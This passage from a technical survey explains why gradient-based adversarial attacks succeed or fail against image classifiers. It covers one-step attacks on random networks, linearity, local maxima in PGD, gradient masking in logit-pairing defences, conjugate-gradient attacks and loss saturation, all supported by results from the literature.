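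This argument uses only the length of the gradient. The gradient's direction may change along the way, since gradient flow follows it. A single long step moves in a straight line, so it also needs the gradient to keep its direction.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that it does for networks with one hidden layer of k neurons,

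f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)) / √k,

where ψ is the activation function, the weight vectors w are random with length about 1, and each a is +1 or −1 at random. With high probability, the output is no larger than a constant, the gradient is no shorter than a constant, and the gradient hardly changes within the distance of the step. Let G be the length of the gradient at x and C the most it can change within a distance s. If f(x) is positive, a step of length s against the gradient gives

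f(after the step) ≤ f(x) − s·(G − C).

With f(x) = 1, G = 1 and C = 0.25, a step of length 2 lowers the output to −0.5 or less, and the class flips.

The gradient hardly changes because few neurons switch, and each of them matters little. In a ReLU network each active neuron adds a vector of length about 1/√k to the gradient, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons, while the whole gradient has a length of about 0.7. For a fixed change of length R, Bubeck and colleagues bound the probability that a given neuron switches by

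R·√(2 ln d / d) + 1/d.

With R = 1 and d = 268,203, this is about 1%, so at most about 100 of the 10,000 neurons are expected to switch. Their contributions have random signs and largely cancel, which leaves a change of about 0.1 in a gradient of length 0.7. This estimate assumes that the change to the input is chosen independently of the weights. An attacker uses the weights to choose it, so the full proof has to bound the largest gradient change anywhere in the ball.

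Shattered gradients do not contradict the theorem because, by the same count, an input and its adversarial version share about 99% of their active neurons here instead of half, and this network has just one hidden layer.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) later extended the one-step result to networks with any fixed number of layers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks, but gave no method of finding them. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) then showed that one gradient step finds them, essentially as close to the original input as possible.

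| Theorem | Random networks covered | What finds the adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth, each layer much narrower than the last | Gradient flow or small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU or smooth activation, width less than exponential in d | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth, no layer extremely narrow compared with the widest | One step |
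| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation (not ReLU), fixed depth, limited growth in width between layers | One step |

Depth has to stay fixed because, as Bartlett and colleagues also proved, a random ReLU network whose depth grows fast enough with the input dimension computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. Their proof for fixed depth also requires the narrowest layer to be wider than the logarithm of the widest layer's width raised to the power 240 for each hidden layer, a condition that no network of practical size meets.

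Small networks still seem to be vulnerable to a single gradient step. Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random ReLU networks for each of many sizes, with one to six hidden layers, and tested 100 random inputs on each. They searched along the first gradient for the shortest step that flipped the sign of the output. With one hidden layer, this worked for every input once the input dimension and the width were both above 50. Deeper networks also reached 100%, but needed larger dimensions and widths.

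### Three distances from an image

Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three scales of change to an input. A macroscopic change is about as long as the input itself, roughly √d. Replacing a photograph of a pig with one of an airliner is a change of this size, and the network may be very far from linear between the two images. A mesoscopic change is much shorter than √d. The adversarial examples in the theorems are at this scale, at a distance of about 1 from the original input, and the random networks are close to linear over that distance.

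The microscopic scale, well below a length of 1, matters only for ReLU networks. These networks are exactly linear inside each region, but their gradient jumps at the borders. A proof based on curvature fails at these jumps because the second derivative does not exist there. Bubeck and colleagues therefore count the neurons that can switch on or off and show that the jumps are too small to matter.

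So the gradient can jump at many borders and still point in nearly the same direction over the whole distance of an attack. Only the total change over that distance matters to the attacker.

### Do trained networks stay close to linear?

Training changes the weights, so the theorems do not automatically apply to trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

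In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell even from odd MNIST digits, after scaling each image to length 28, the square root of 784. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found adversarial examples a few units away, while the theory for random networks suggests a distance of about 1. This supports the predicted distance but is weak evidence of linearity, since gradient descent can change direction between steps.

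Carlini and Wagner tested linearity by constructing a targeted adversarial example for each of the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, then following the straight line from the original image to the adversarial one. The target class's logit rose mostly linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9 between logit and distance.

A curve can bend a lot and still have a correlation of 0.9 with a straight line. For example, t² between 0 and 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line, although its slope rises from 0 to 2. The direction tested also came from a finished attack, so the result shows that a fairly straight route to an adversarial example exists, but not that the gradient at the original image points along it.

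Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how well the gradient predicts an attack's success. They trained many convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using several kinds of adversarial training and several penalties on gradient size. They then attacked the networks with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 brightness levels. A network's average gradient size predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, regardless of training method. This suggests that the linear part of the loss explains most of the damage at this distance.

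The linear approximation gets worse further from the original image. At 4/255, about three times that distance, a single signed step against the ordinary ResNet-18 was much weaker than seven steps of PGD. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but it suggests that an ordinary network is linear enough for one step to fool it on most images, but too curved for that step to be nearly as strong as the best attack.

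Adversarial training can make a single step less effective even though it makes the surface straighter. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, training on FGSM examples reduced the maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86% to 90%.

Straightness and steepness are separate properties of a loss surface. On a straight surface, the distance to a mistake is the required rise in loss divided by the slope. If the loss has to rise by 1, the mistake is 0.1 away when the slope is 10 and 1 away when the slope is 1. Linearity therefore makes a network easy to fool only when the slope is steep, as it usually is when the input has many values. This distinction also resolves most of the apparent conflict with the finding of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that straighter surfaces are more robust,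 because their bounds compare surfaces with the same slope, where extra upward curvature brings the mistake closer.

### MALT, an attack that relies on linearity

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, chose target classes using the network's linearity over the distance an attack moves the input. Each ImageNet image has 999 wrong classes, and trying to target them all takes too long. AutoAttack, a standard robustness test made up of four attacks, aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.

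The class with the highest logit is not always the easiest to reach. For a linear classifier, the Euclidean distance to class i is

(logit of the current class − logit of class i) / ‖difference between their gradients‖.

Suppose class A's logit is 2 below the current class's and the gap closes by 1 per unit of distance, while class B's logit is 6 below but its gap closes by 4 per unit. Class A is then 2 units away and class B only 1.5. MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting) calculates this distance at the original image for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then attacks the nearest nine with 100 steps each of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On one ImageNet image that AutoAttack had failed to break, MALT succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest logit.

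Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack on nine adversarially trained networks, with per-pixel limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did and usually on a few more, so robust accuracy was 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. MALT was about 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100 and five times faster on ImageNet.

Little of that speed comes from the linear rule. In the worst case, AutoAttack needs 9,727 forward or backward passes per image and MALT needs 1,900, mainly because MALT leaves out AutoAttack's other attacks. Melamed and colleagues also ran the same APGD attack against the nine classes with the highest logits. On Swin-L, an adversarially trained vision transformer, this gave a robust accuracy of 59.94%, compared with 59.90% for AutoAttack and 59.84% for MALT. The linear rule therefore picks slightly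 better targets than the usual choice, lowering robust accuracy by 0.10 points, or about five of the 5,000 test images.

Their measurements of the gradient are more informative. They moved from each test image to the edge of the allowed set in 100 equal steps and recalculated the gradient after each step, on Swin-L and on a convolutional network for CIFAR-100. The gradient hardly changed when they moved in a random direction. When they moved in the direction of the gradient, it changed little from one step to the next, but the changes accumulated. The loss surface therefore looks more like a steady bend than an oscillation, at least on adversarially trained networks.

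If the theory of random networks fully applied, the relative change should shrink as the input dimension grows, but it was nearly the same for both networks, although the ImageNet inputs have almost 50 times as many values. The networks and the limits also differed, so this neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. The logits followed a less straight path on an image that AutoAttack could not break. Melamed and colleagues suspect that such images are hard to attack because the network is less linear around them.

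They also proved that some linearity survives training. Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function whose slope never falls to zero, trained on data that lies in a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input. Gradient descent changes the hidden neurons' weight vectors only by adding combinations of training inputs, so the parts of those vectors at right angles to the data keep their random starting values. In these directions the trained network is as close to linear as a random one, and earlier work had shown that adversarial examples exist there. Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, but the theorem gives a concrete reason why a trained network might keep some of the geometry of an untrained one.

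### Straight values with an unstable gradient

Carlini and Wagner's correlation describes the values of a logit, not its gradient. The function t + 0.01 sin(1000t) would score almost perfectly on their test, even though its slope swings between −9 and 11. A network could therefore have nearly linear logits over the distance of an attack and still have the fluctuating gradients that Smilkov and colleagues plotted. The theorems for one-step attacks rule this out for random networks, because they bound the change in the gradient.

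A noisy gradient can still be useful when a network has thousands of inputs, whereas with a single input, a gradient with the wrong sign sends the attacker the wrong way. Suppose the gradient is the sum of a steady part, which is the same at all nearby points, and a fluctuating part three times as long, which points in an unrelated direction at each point. In so many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so the gradients at two neighbouring points have a cosine of only 0.1 and look almost unrelated. Yet each has a cosine of 0.32 with the steady part. If the fluctuations cancel over the length of the step, a single step along either gradient achieves 32% of the rise from an equally long step along the steady part. A step in a random direction in 268,203 dimensions would typically achieve 0.2%.

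Recalculating the gradient after each step helps further. Over seven short plain steps, the steady parts add up while the fluctuating parts partly cancel, and the cosine between the total change and the steady part rises to 0.66. A large advantage for PGD over a single step is therefore consistent with either a noisy gradient or a smoothly curved surface.

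## Do local maxima trap an attack?

On most networks researchers have tested, stopping at a local maximum weakens an attack only slightly. On a few, it weakens the attack enough to make a vulnerable network look robust.

### The worst case

No known method quickly finds an adversarial example for every network that has one. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example when the change to each pixel is limited. Nobody has found a fast general method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would yield fast methods for all the others.

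Another member of that family is 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula. ReLUs can compute such a formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. With m clauses, adding up these values, subtracting m − 1 and applying one more ReLU gives 1 if every clause holds and 0 otherwise. Further ReLUs can round the inputs to 0 or 1. Anyone who could always find an input that changes this network's output could therefore solve any 3SAT problem.

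Marro and Lombardi chose networks that encode logic puzzles, without regard to how likely such networks are in practice, and image classifiers are not trained to encode such puzzles. The theorem makes it very unlikely that a fast attack exists that never fails, but we cannot infer from it how often PGD fails on an ordinary classifier.

### Where the maxima lie

In a ReLU network, the logits z are linear in the pixels inside each linear region. The cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is

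L = ln(e^z₁ + … + e^zₖ) − z_y.

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, meaning it is straight or bends upwards in every direction. Subtracting the linear term z_y keeps it convex. Inside a region, the loss can therefore have a valley but no peak. It can bend downwards only at a kink, such as the one in the earlier two-neuron example where the slope drops from 1 to −1. Apart from places where the loss is constant, every local maximum lies on the border of a region or at the limit on the change.

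A loss surface can have several maxima even if it has no kinks. Suppose an attack can change a single pixel by an amount δ of at most 0.1 in either direction, and there are three classes. The correct class has a logit of 2, and the wrong classes have logits of 30δ and −30δ. The loss is 0.24 at δ = 0 and rises to a maximum of 1.32 at both δ = 0.1 and δ = −0.1, where one of the wrong classes has the highest logit. The gradient is zero at δ = 0, so a gradient attack that starts from the unaltered image never moves. Starting from a random point solves this, and repeating the attack from several random points (random restarts) can find both maxima.

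If one linear region covers the whole allowed set for a larger image, the loss is highest at a corner of that set, where every pixel has changed by exactly ε. The allowed set for an MNIST digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and the best corner can differ for each wrong class.

### 100,000 random starts per image

Mądry and colleagues measured how much the starting point matters for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. They took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points within the per-pixel limit around each image, and ran each attack until its loss levelled off.

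The runs ended at many different points, which were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, with angles between them close to 90°. The loss fell and then rose again along the straight line between two end points, as in the three-class example, which suggests that they were separate maxima. Distance alone would not prove this, because a pixel with no effect on the loss keeps its random starting value. Some of the changes pointed slightly against the gradient at the original image, so following that gradient is not the only way to reach a higher loss.

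Yet the maxima that different runs reached for each image had tightly clustered losses, with no extreme outliers, so another restart would rarely have found a much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD.

They acknowledged that a much higher maximum could still exist if very few starting points lead to it. If one start in 100,000 leads to it, 100,000 random starts will all miss it 37% of the time. With many pixels, useful starting points can be far rarer. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a region that spans half of the allowed range in each pixel contains only about one in 10²³⁶ of the possible starts. Ten images from two datasets are also limited evidence about other models.

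The runs used signed steps, so they do not test plain gradient ascent. Because a signed step of fixed size never shrinks, the loss can level off before the attack reaches a maximum. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that PGD often enters a cycle on images it cannot break. The attack is deterministic after its random start, so once it returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same steps forever. Stopping once the attack cycled often cut the number of steps tenfold on ImageNet networks without weakening the attack.

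The shape of the loss curve is also a poor guide to robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves.

Even small differences between maxima can decide whether an image close to the decision boundary is misclassified. Mądry and colleagues found the following robust accuracies for their adversarially trained MNIST network:

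| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

A higher loss does not always mean a better attack. If the correct class has a probability of 0.30 and seven wrong classes have 0.10 each, the loss is 1.20 but the network is still right. If the correct class has 0.45 and a single wrong class has 0.55, the loss is only 0.80 but the network is wrong. *SDM* (2026) found this problem on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255. On images where its own attack succeeded and PGD failed, its examples had an average loss of 1.03, lower than PGD's 1.19.

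### Logit pairing

In 2018 Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed three defences that act on a network's logits during training. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of an image and those of its attacked copy. The other two take less computation and use no attacked images. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of different ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. All three seemed to protect networks against PGD.

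In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked an ImageNet network released by the method's designers. The designers had reported a robust accuracy of 27.9% under targeted attacks with a per-pixel limit of 16/255. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label on 98.6% of images. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures are not strictly comparable, because the designers said theirs came from different, unreleased networks.

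Plots of the loss around test images showed that adversarial logit pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the image. PGD took more steps but still converged, so on this network the bumps mostly slowed the attack.

The starting point mattered far more for the cheaper defences. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained networks with all three methods and attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset. They began with a short PGD attack from one random start, then used more and larger steps, and finally added restarts:

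| Dataset and training method | Short attack | More and larger steps | With restarts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
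| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST, the limit was 0.3. The short attack took 40 steps of 0.01, the longer one took 200 steps of about 0.2, and the attack in the last column used 10,000 starts. On the other two datasets, the limit was 16/255. The short attack took 10 steps of 2/255, the longer one took 400 steps of 4/255, and the attack in the last column used 100 starts. The designers had released the Tiny ImageNet network with adversarial logit pairing.

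The short attack was weak partly because it could not move some pixels far enough, which is unrelated to bumps in the loss surface. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the allowed range is up to 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near one end cannot reach the other.

That does not explain the effect of the restarts, which cut the accuracy of the logit-squeezing network on MNIST by another 34 percentage points. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single digits for the network with clean logit pairing. For some digits, only runs from a good starting point reached a loss above 2.30. Above that level, the correct class has a probability below 10%, so a ten-class network must be wrong. The tight clusters of final losses that Mądry and colleagues found therefore do not occur in all neural networks.

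Another attack, SPSA, estimates the slope from the loss at nearby points, without backpropagation. From a single starting point, it left the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy. The loss surface itself therefore seems to cause the difficulty, which makes this a case of gradient masking.

Adversarial logit pairing did better on the two smaller datasets. Without additional adversarial training, its robust accuracy under the strongest attack was 88.9% on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than that of adversarial training alone.

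### A guarantee for plain steps

Experiments with restarts cannot guarantee that an attack reaches a local maximum rather than stalling near a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that plain gradient ascent with projection does not stall this way on one type of network. Their theorem assumes a Euclidean limit on the perturbation, a squared-error loss, and a network with one hidden layer, random weights and softplus activations (a smooth version of the ReLU).

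In the proof, the attack starts at a random point. Inside the allowed ball the gradient is never zero, so each step raises the loss until the change reaches its maximum length. On the surface of the ball, the attack can stop only where the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. Such a point is a local maximum on the surface if the gradient points outwards and a local minimum if it points inwards. Deng and colleagues showed that none of these points is a saddle and that a random start is very unlikely to lead to a minimum.

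For an input with d values, the theorem requires a hidden layer with at least about d^2.5 neurons and a small enough limit. With a step size of η, the attack then comes within about √η of a local maximum in at most about 1/η² steps. Ignoring constants, a network that takes MNIST digits would need 17 million hidden neurons, and getting within 0.01 of a maximum could take 100 million steps. Practical attacks use far fewer steps, so the theorem is useful mainly for showing what makes the search easy.

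If the limit on the perturbation's size is small enough, the gradients at all allowed points are nearly parallel. Only one point on the surface of the allowed region then has a gradient pointing straight outwards, so there is a single maximum and the attack finds it. The same near-linearity lets one step fool a random network.

Adversarial training can make the search harder. Deng and colleagues started attacks on an MNIST network from points where the loss was lowest. The attacks escaped these points easily early in training, but much more slowly after many epochs. One reason the researchers give is that the gradient shrinks as the network's output approaches the correct label.

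### The gap to the true maximum

For small ReLU networks, a solver can find the true optimum by searching over which neurons are on or off. Fixing every neuron's state makes the network linear, so the best change to the input is easy to find. Trying every combination would take far too long, so branch-and-bound methods fix a few neurons at a time and calculate an upper bound on the damage any change could do with the rest undecided. If that bound is too small to cause a mistake, the solver can discard every combination that includes those fixed states.

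On average, the best of several ordinary attacks comes close to the optimum. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks, including PGD, on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared the nearest adversarial example that any of them found with the nearest one that exists. The example the attacks found was on average 4.1% farther from the original image than the nearest one on MNIST, and 2.2% farther on CIFAR-10. Although the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, the calculations took about 45,000 processor-core hours. The averages leave out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases where the solver did not establish the exact optimum.

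Individual attacks can miss the true maximum by more. In *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared the values found by FGSM, PGD and L-BFGS with the true maximum on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions and for locating an aircraft on a taxiway. L-BFGS came closest, but the gap was substantial in some cases. These attacks maximised the networks' outputs instead of a cross-entropy loss.

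Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, looked for adversarial examples on images where strong attacks had failed. Those attacks were two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, followed by AutoAttack. They excluded images that a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists, had shown to be safe. Their branch-and-bound attack succeeded on 20 of the 47 remaining images for one MNIST network, 32 of 616 for another, and 36 of 2,537 across four CIFAR-10 networks.

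These counts put limits on the error of ordinary attacks. The earlier attacks overestimated the second MNIST network's robust accuracy by at least 0.32 percentage points, because they missed adversarial examples for 32 of the 10,000 test images. If all 616 hard images have adversarial examples, the overestimate would be 6.16 points.

*Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) reports a much larger gap on another adversarially trained MNIST network. PGD succeeded on 4.92% of images even when run to convergence, while a method that also accounts for which neurons are active succeeded on 27.93%. Convergence is therefore weak evidence that an attack has found the highest loss.

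Researchers can also deliberately hide adversarial examples from PGD. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this in *SoundnessBench* to catch verifiers that wrongly declare a network safe. They made random changes to certain inputs and trained networks to misclassify those altered inputs, while also training them to resist PGD. After they discarded every planted example that a stronger attack could find, 206 remained in 26 networks. These examples exposed errors in three leading verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also includes tasks with adversarial examples designed to be hard for PGD to find.

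Zhou and colleagues had to limit how far the wrong class's logit rose above the correct class's, because attacks found the hidden examples more easily when the gap was larger. This suggests that a maximum just high enough to cause a mistake is easier to hide than the much higher isolated peaks that Mądry and colleagues could not rule out.

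## Why is the plain gradient step weak under a per-pixel limit?

A plain gradient step moves each pixel in proportion to its slope, but a per-pixel limit lets every pixel change by the same maximum amount. In the earlier three-pixel example, the gradient was (0.8, −0.1, 0.02) and the limit was 0.1. If the gradient stayed the same throughout the attack, the first pixel would reach its limit once the step sizes added up to 0.125. The second would need a total of 1 and the third a total of 5, so an attack that stops early moves the third pixel only a small part of the way to its limit.

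On a straight surface, a very large step would solve this. A step of size 5 gives (4, −0.5, 0.1), which clipping turns into (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), the same result as a signed step of 0.1. No allowed change raises the loss more on such a surface. On a curved surface, however, a step large enough for the pixels with small slopes can move the others from one end of their allowed range to the other.

### Unequal curvature

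Take the earlier surface with a single peak, where the loss falls away by

½(100a² + b²),

and a and b are the distances from the peak in two pixels. With a step size of 0.019, each plain step multiplies a by −0.9 and b by 0.981. The first pixel jumps to the other side of the peak at every step, while the second needs about 120 steps to get ten times closer. The earlier step size of 0.01 stops the jumping but makes the second pixel even slower.

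Such a problem is called ill-conditioned. A gradient entry measures the slope, not the distance left to the peak. At a = 0.01 and b = 1, both entries have size 1, although the second pixel is 100 times further from the peak. Even with the best length for every step, plain gradient ascent from this point would get only 2% closer to the peak each time.

The conjugate gradient method (1952) adds part of the previous direction to each new gradient. From (0.01, 1), the first step goes in the direction (−1, −1). With the best step length, it ends at (−0.0098, 0.98), where the gradient is (0.98, −0.98). Adding 0.96 times the previous direction gives (0.02, −1.94), which points at the peak, so the second step reaches it. On a quadratic surface like this one with n pixels, the method reaches the peak in at most n steps if each has exactly the right length.

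In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) introduced ACG, an attack that uses the conjugate gradient method because ill-conditioning sometimes weakens attacks that follow the steepest direction. They compared ACG with APGD on 64 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attack. Both attacks used a per-pixel limit, the same automatic rule for the step size, and 100 steps from each of five starting points. ACG fooled 63 of the 64 networks on more images than APGD did. Its lead was usually around half a percentage point, but on one network it was 6.1 points. On about three quarters of the networks, ACG with a single start did at least as well as APGD with five.

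This success is weak evidence about unequal curvature, which Yamamura and colleagues did not measure. ACG uses only the sign of each component of the conjugate direction, so it discards their relative sizes, which make the direction useful on an ill-conditioned surface. In the two-pixel example, the conjugate direction (0.02, −1.94) has the same signs as the gradient (0.98, −0.98), so a signed attack would take the same step with either.

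Their other experiments suggest that ACG succeeds more often because it searches more widely. During an attack, the wrong class with the highest logit changed at least once on 42% of images with ACG and on 1% with APGD. On images where only ACG succeeded, the two attacks ended up with different wrong classes 96% of the time. The conjugate direction helped only at the start. On the network where ACG led by 6.1 points, it caused misclassification on 55.8% of images, and it did equally well when it switched to the ordinary gradient after the first reduction in step size. When it used the ordinary gradient first and the conjugate direction later, the success rate was between 49.7% and 50.9%, close to APGD's 49.7%.

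A further test supports the same conclusion. Theorists often require the weight on the previous direction to be zero or positive, which helps them prove that the method converges. When the researchers applied this rule to ACG and tested it on three networks, ACG fell slightly behind APGD on two of them and lost most of its lead on the third. We would not expect a standard safeguard to do so much damage if ACG worked by correcting for unequal curvature.

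Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, later found that the weight on the previous direction sometimes reached about 500, so the new direction was almost the same as the old one. They reduced the weight when this happened and kept the first, largest step size for at least 43% of the attack instead of 22%. The search points moved further apart, the leading wrong class changed more often, and robust accuracy fell by up to another 0.4 points on most of the 30 networks.

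### Alternating between competing terms

Kinks can also stall plain descent. The function

x² + 2|y|

is the larger of x² + 2y and x² − 2y. Its slope in y is 2 or −2, no matter how close y is to zero. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent from y = 0.1 goes to −0.1, then back to 0.1, and so on forever, while x shrinks by a fifth at each step. Each step lowers the larger of the two terms but raises the other, which then becomes the larger one.

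Grindstaff, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks*, proposed this as a reason why networks that end in a "tropical" layer resist attack. This layer measures the distance between the previous layer's output and a reference vector for each class. It subtracts one vector from the other and takes the largest entry of the result minus the smallest. The gradient of each distance therefore depends on only two entries, and a step that improves those two can make the rest worse.

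Grindstaff and colleagues tested two small networks on MNIST with Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack. With an ordinary last layer, the attack succeeded on 97% of images for both networks. With a tropical layer, it succeeded on 42% for one network and 61% for the other. They then changed the attack's objective to penalise every entry close to the largest or smallest, and success rose to 63% and 72%. Using ten random starting points per image raised it to 87% and 98%.

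Changing the objective closed less than half of the gap on either network, so alternation explains at most part of it. Tropical layers also take maxima over many entries. The usual attack losses contain a maximum over the wrong classes, but the researchers expect this to cause little trouble because there are only a few classes.

The per-pixel limit can also cause oscillation. Carlini and Wagner first tried to keep the changes small by adding the size of the largest pixel change to the objective. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, only the first is penalised. Descent shrinks that change while the other grows, until the other is larger and is penalised instead. This oscillation came from the form of the penalty, not from the network's loss surface. Carlini and Wagner solved it by penalising all changes above a threshold, which they lowered by 10% whenever every change was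 below it. PGD avoids it by clipping the pixels instead of penalising them.

### Very small gradients

Input gradients can be so short that a plain step hardly moves the image. AI Village's *Gradient Attacks*, a tutorial for practitioners, reports gradients between 0.000002 and 0.003 long for a sample of images with 3,072 values each. Changing every value by 8/255 moves an image a distance of 1.74. To move that far in one plain step, an attacker would need a step size of about 580 for the image with the longest gradient and about 870,000 for the one with the shortest.

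The best step size also changes during an attack, because the factor 1 − p in the two-class gradient grows as the network becomes less certain. If p falls from 0.9999 to 0.5, this factor alone multiplies the gradient's length by 5,000.

In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had to try step sizes of 1, 3, 10, 30 and so on, up to at least 30,000, to test plain steps fairly. For signed steps, they needed only seven values between 0.2 and 2 times the per-pixel limit, because the length of a signed step does not depend on the gradient's length.

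Instead of taking the sign, the AI Village tutorial divides the gradient by its length, so that every step has the same length while the pixels keep their relative changes. One step size then works for many images, but pixels with small slopes still move much less than the others. Suppose the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, and the attacker takes a step of length 1.74 under a limit of 8/255. About 32% of the pixel values would overshoot the limit, and 8% would move by less than a tenth of it.

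### Saturated cross-entropy

The factor 1 − p is the two-class case of a more general problem. With any number of classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where y is the correct class, z stands for the logits, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, all of these weights are close to zero, and the loss has saturated.

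Signed steps can fail too when the network is extremely confident. If the correct class's logit is 200 above the only other one, the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic, which most networks use, rounds a number that small to zero. The computed gradient is then also zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, a signed step leaves the input unchanged. Dividing both logits by 100 reduces the gap to 2 and raises the wrong class's probability to 12%, without changing which class the network chooses.

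Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested this on a CIFAR-10 network that its designers had presented as robust. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran 100 steps of signed PGD each time, with a per-pixel limit of 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made PGD effective and gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

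Carlini and Wagner had found the same failure in defensive distillation, a training method that had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The method divides the logits by a constant, such as 100, during training but not afterwards, so the finished network produces much larger logits. Their absolute values added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounded to zero, so L-BFGS stopped without making progress. L-BFGS worked again with a loss based directly on the logits. But FGSM still failed even after the logits had been divided by the same constant, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

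A loss that skips the softmax avoids most of this. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so its gradient has no factor that vanishes when the network is confident. Croce and Hein divided this difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct logit is 10 and the next two are 6 and 2, their loss is −4/8 = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if all three logits are multiplied by 100.

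The choice of loss matters even for signed attacks. Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks designed to resist changes under a per-pixel limit, using signed PGD with momentum and steps of a quarter of the limit. The average robust accuracy was 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 50.5% with their own loss. Saturation is therefore partly a weakness of the loss function, although it affects plain steps sooner because they shrink with the gradient.

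### Clipping and the size of the gradient

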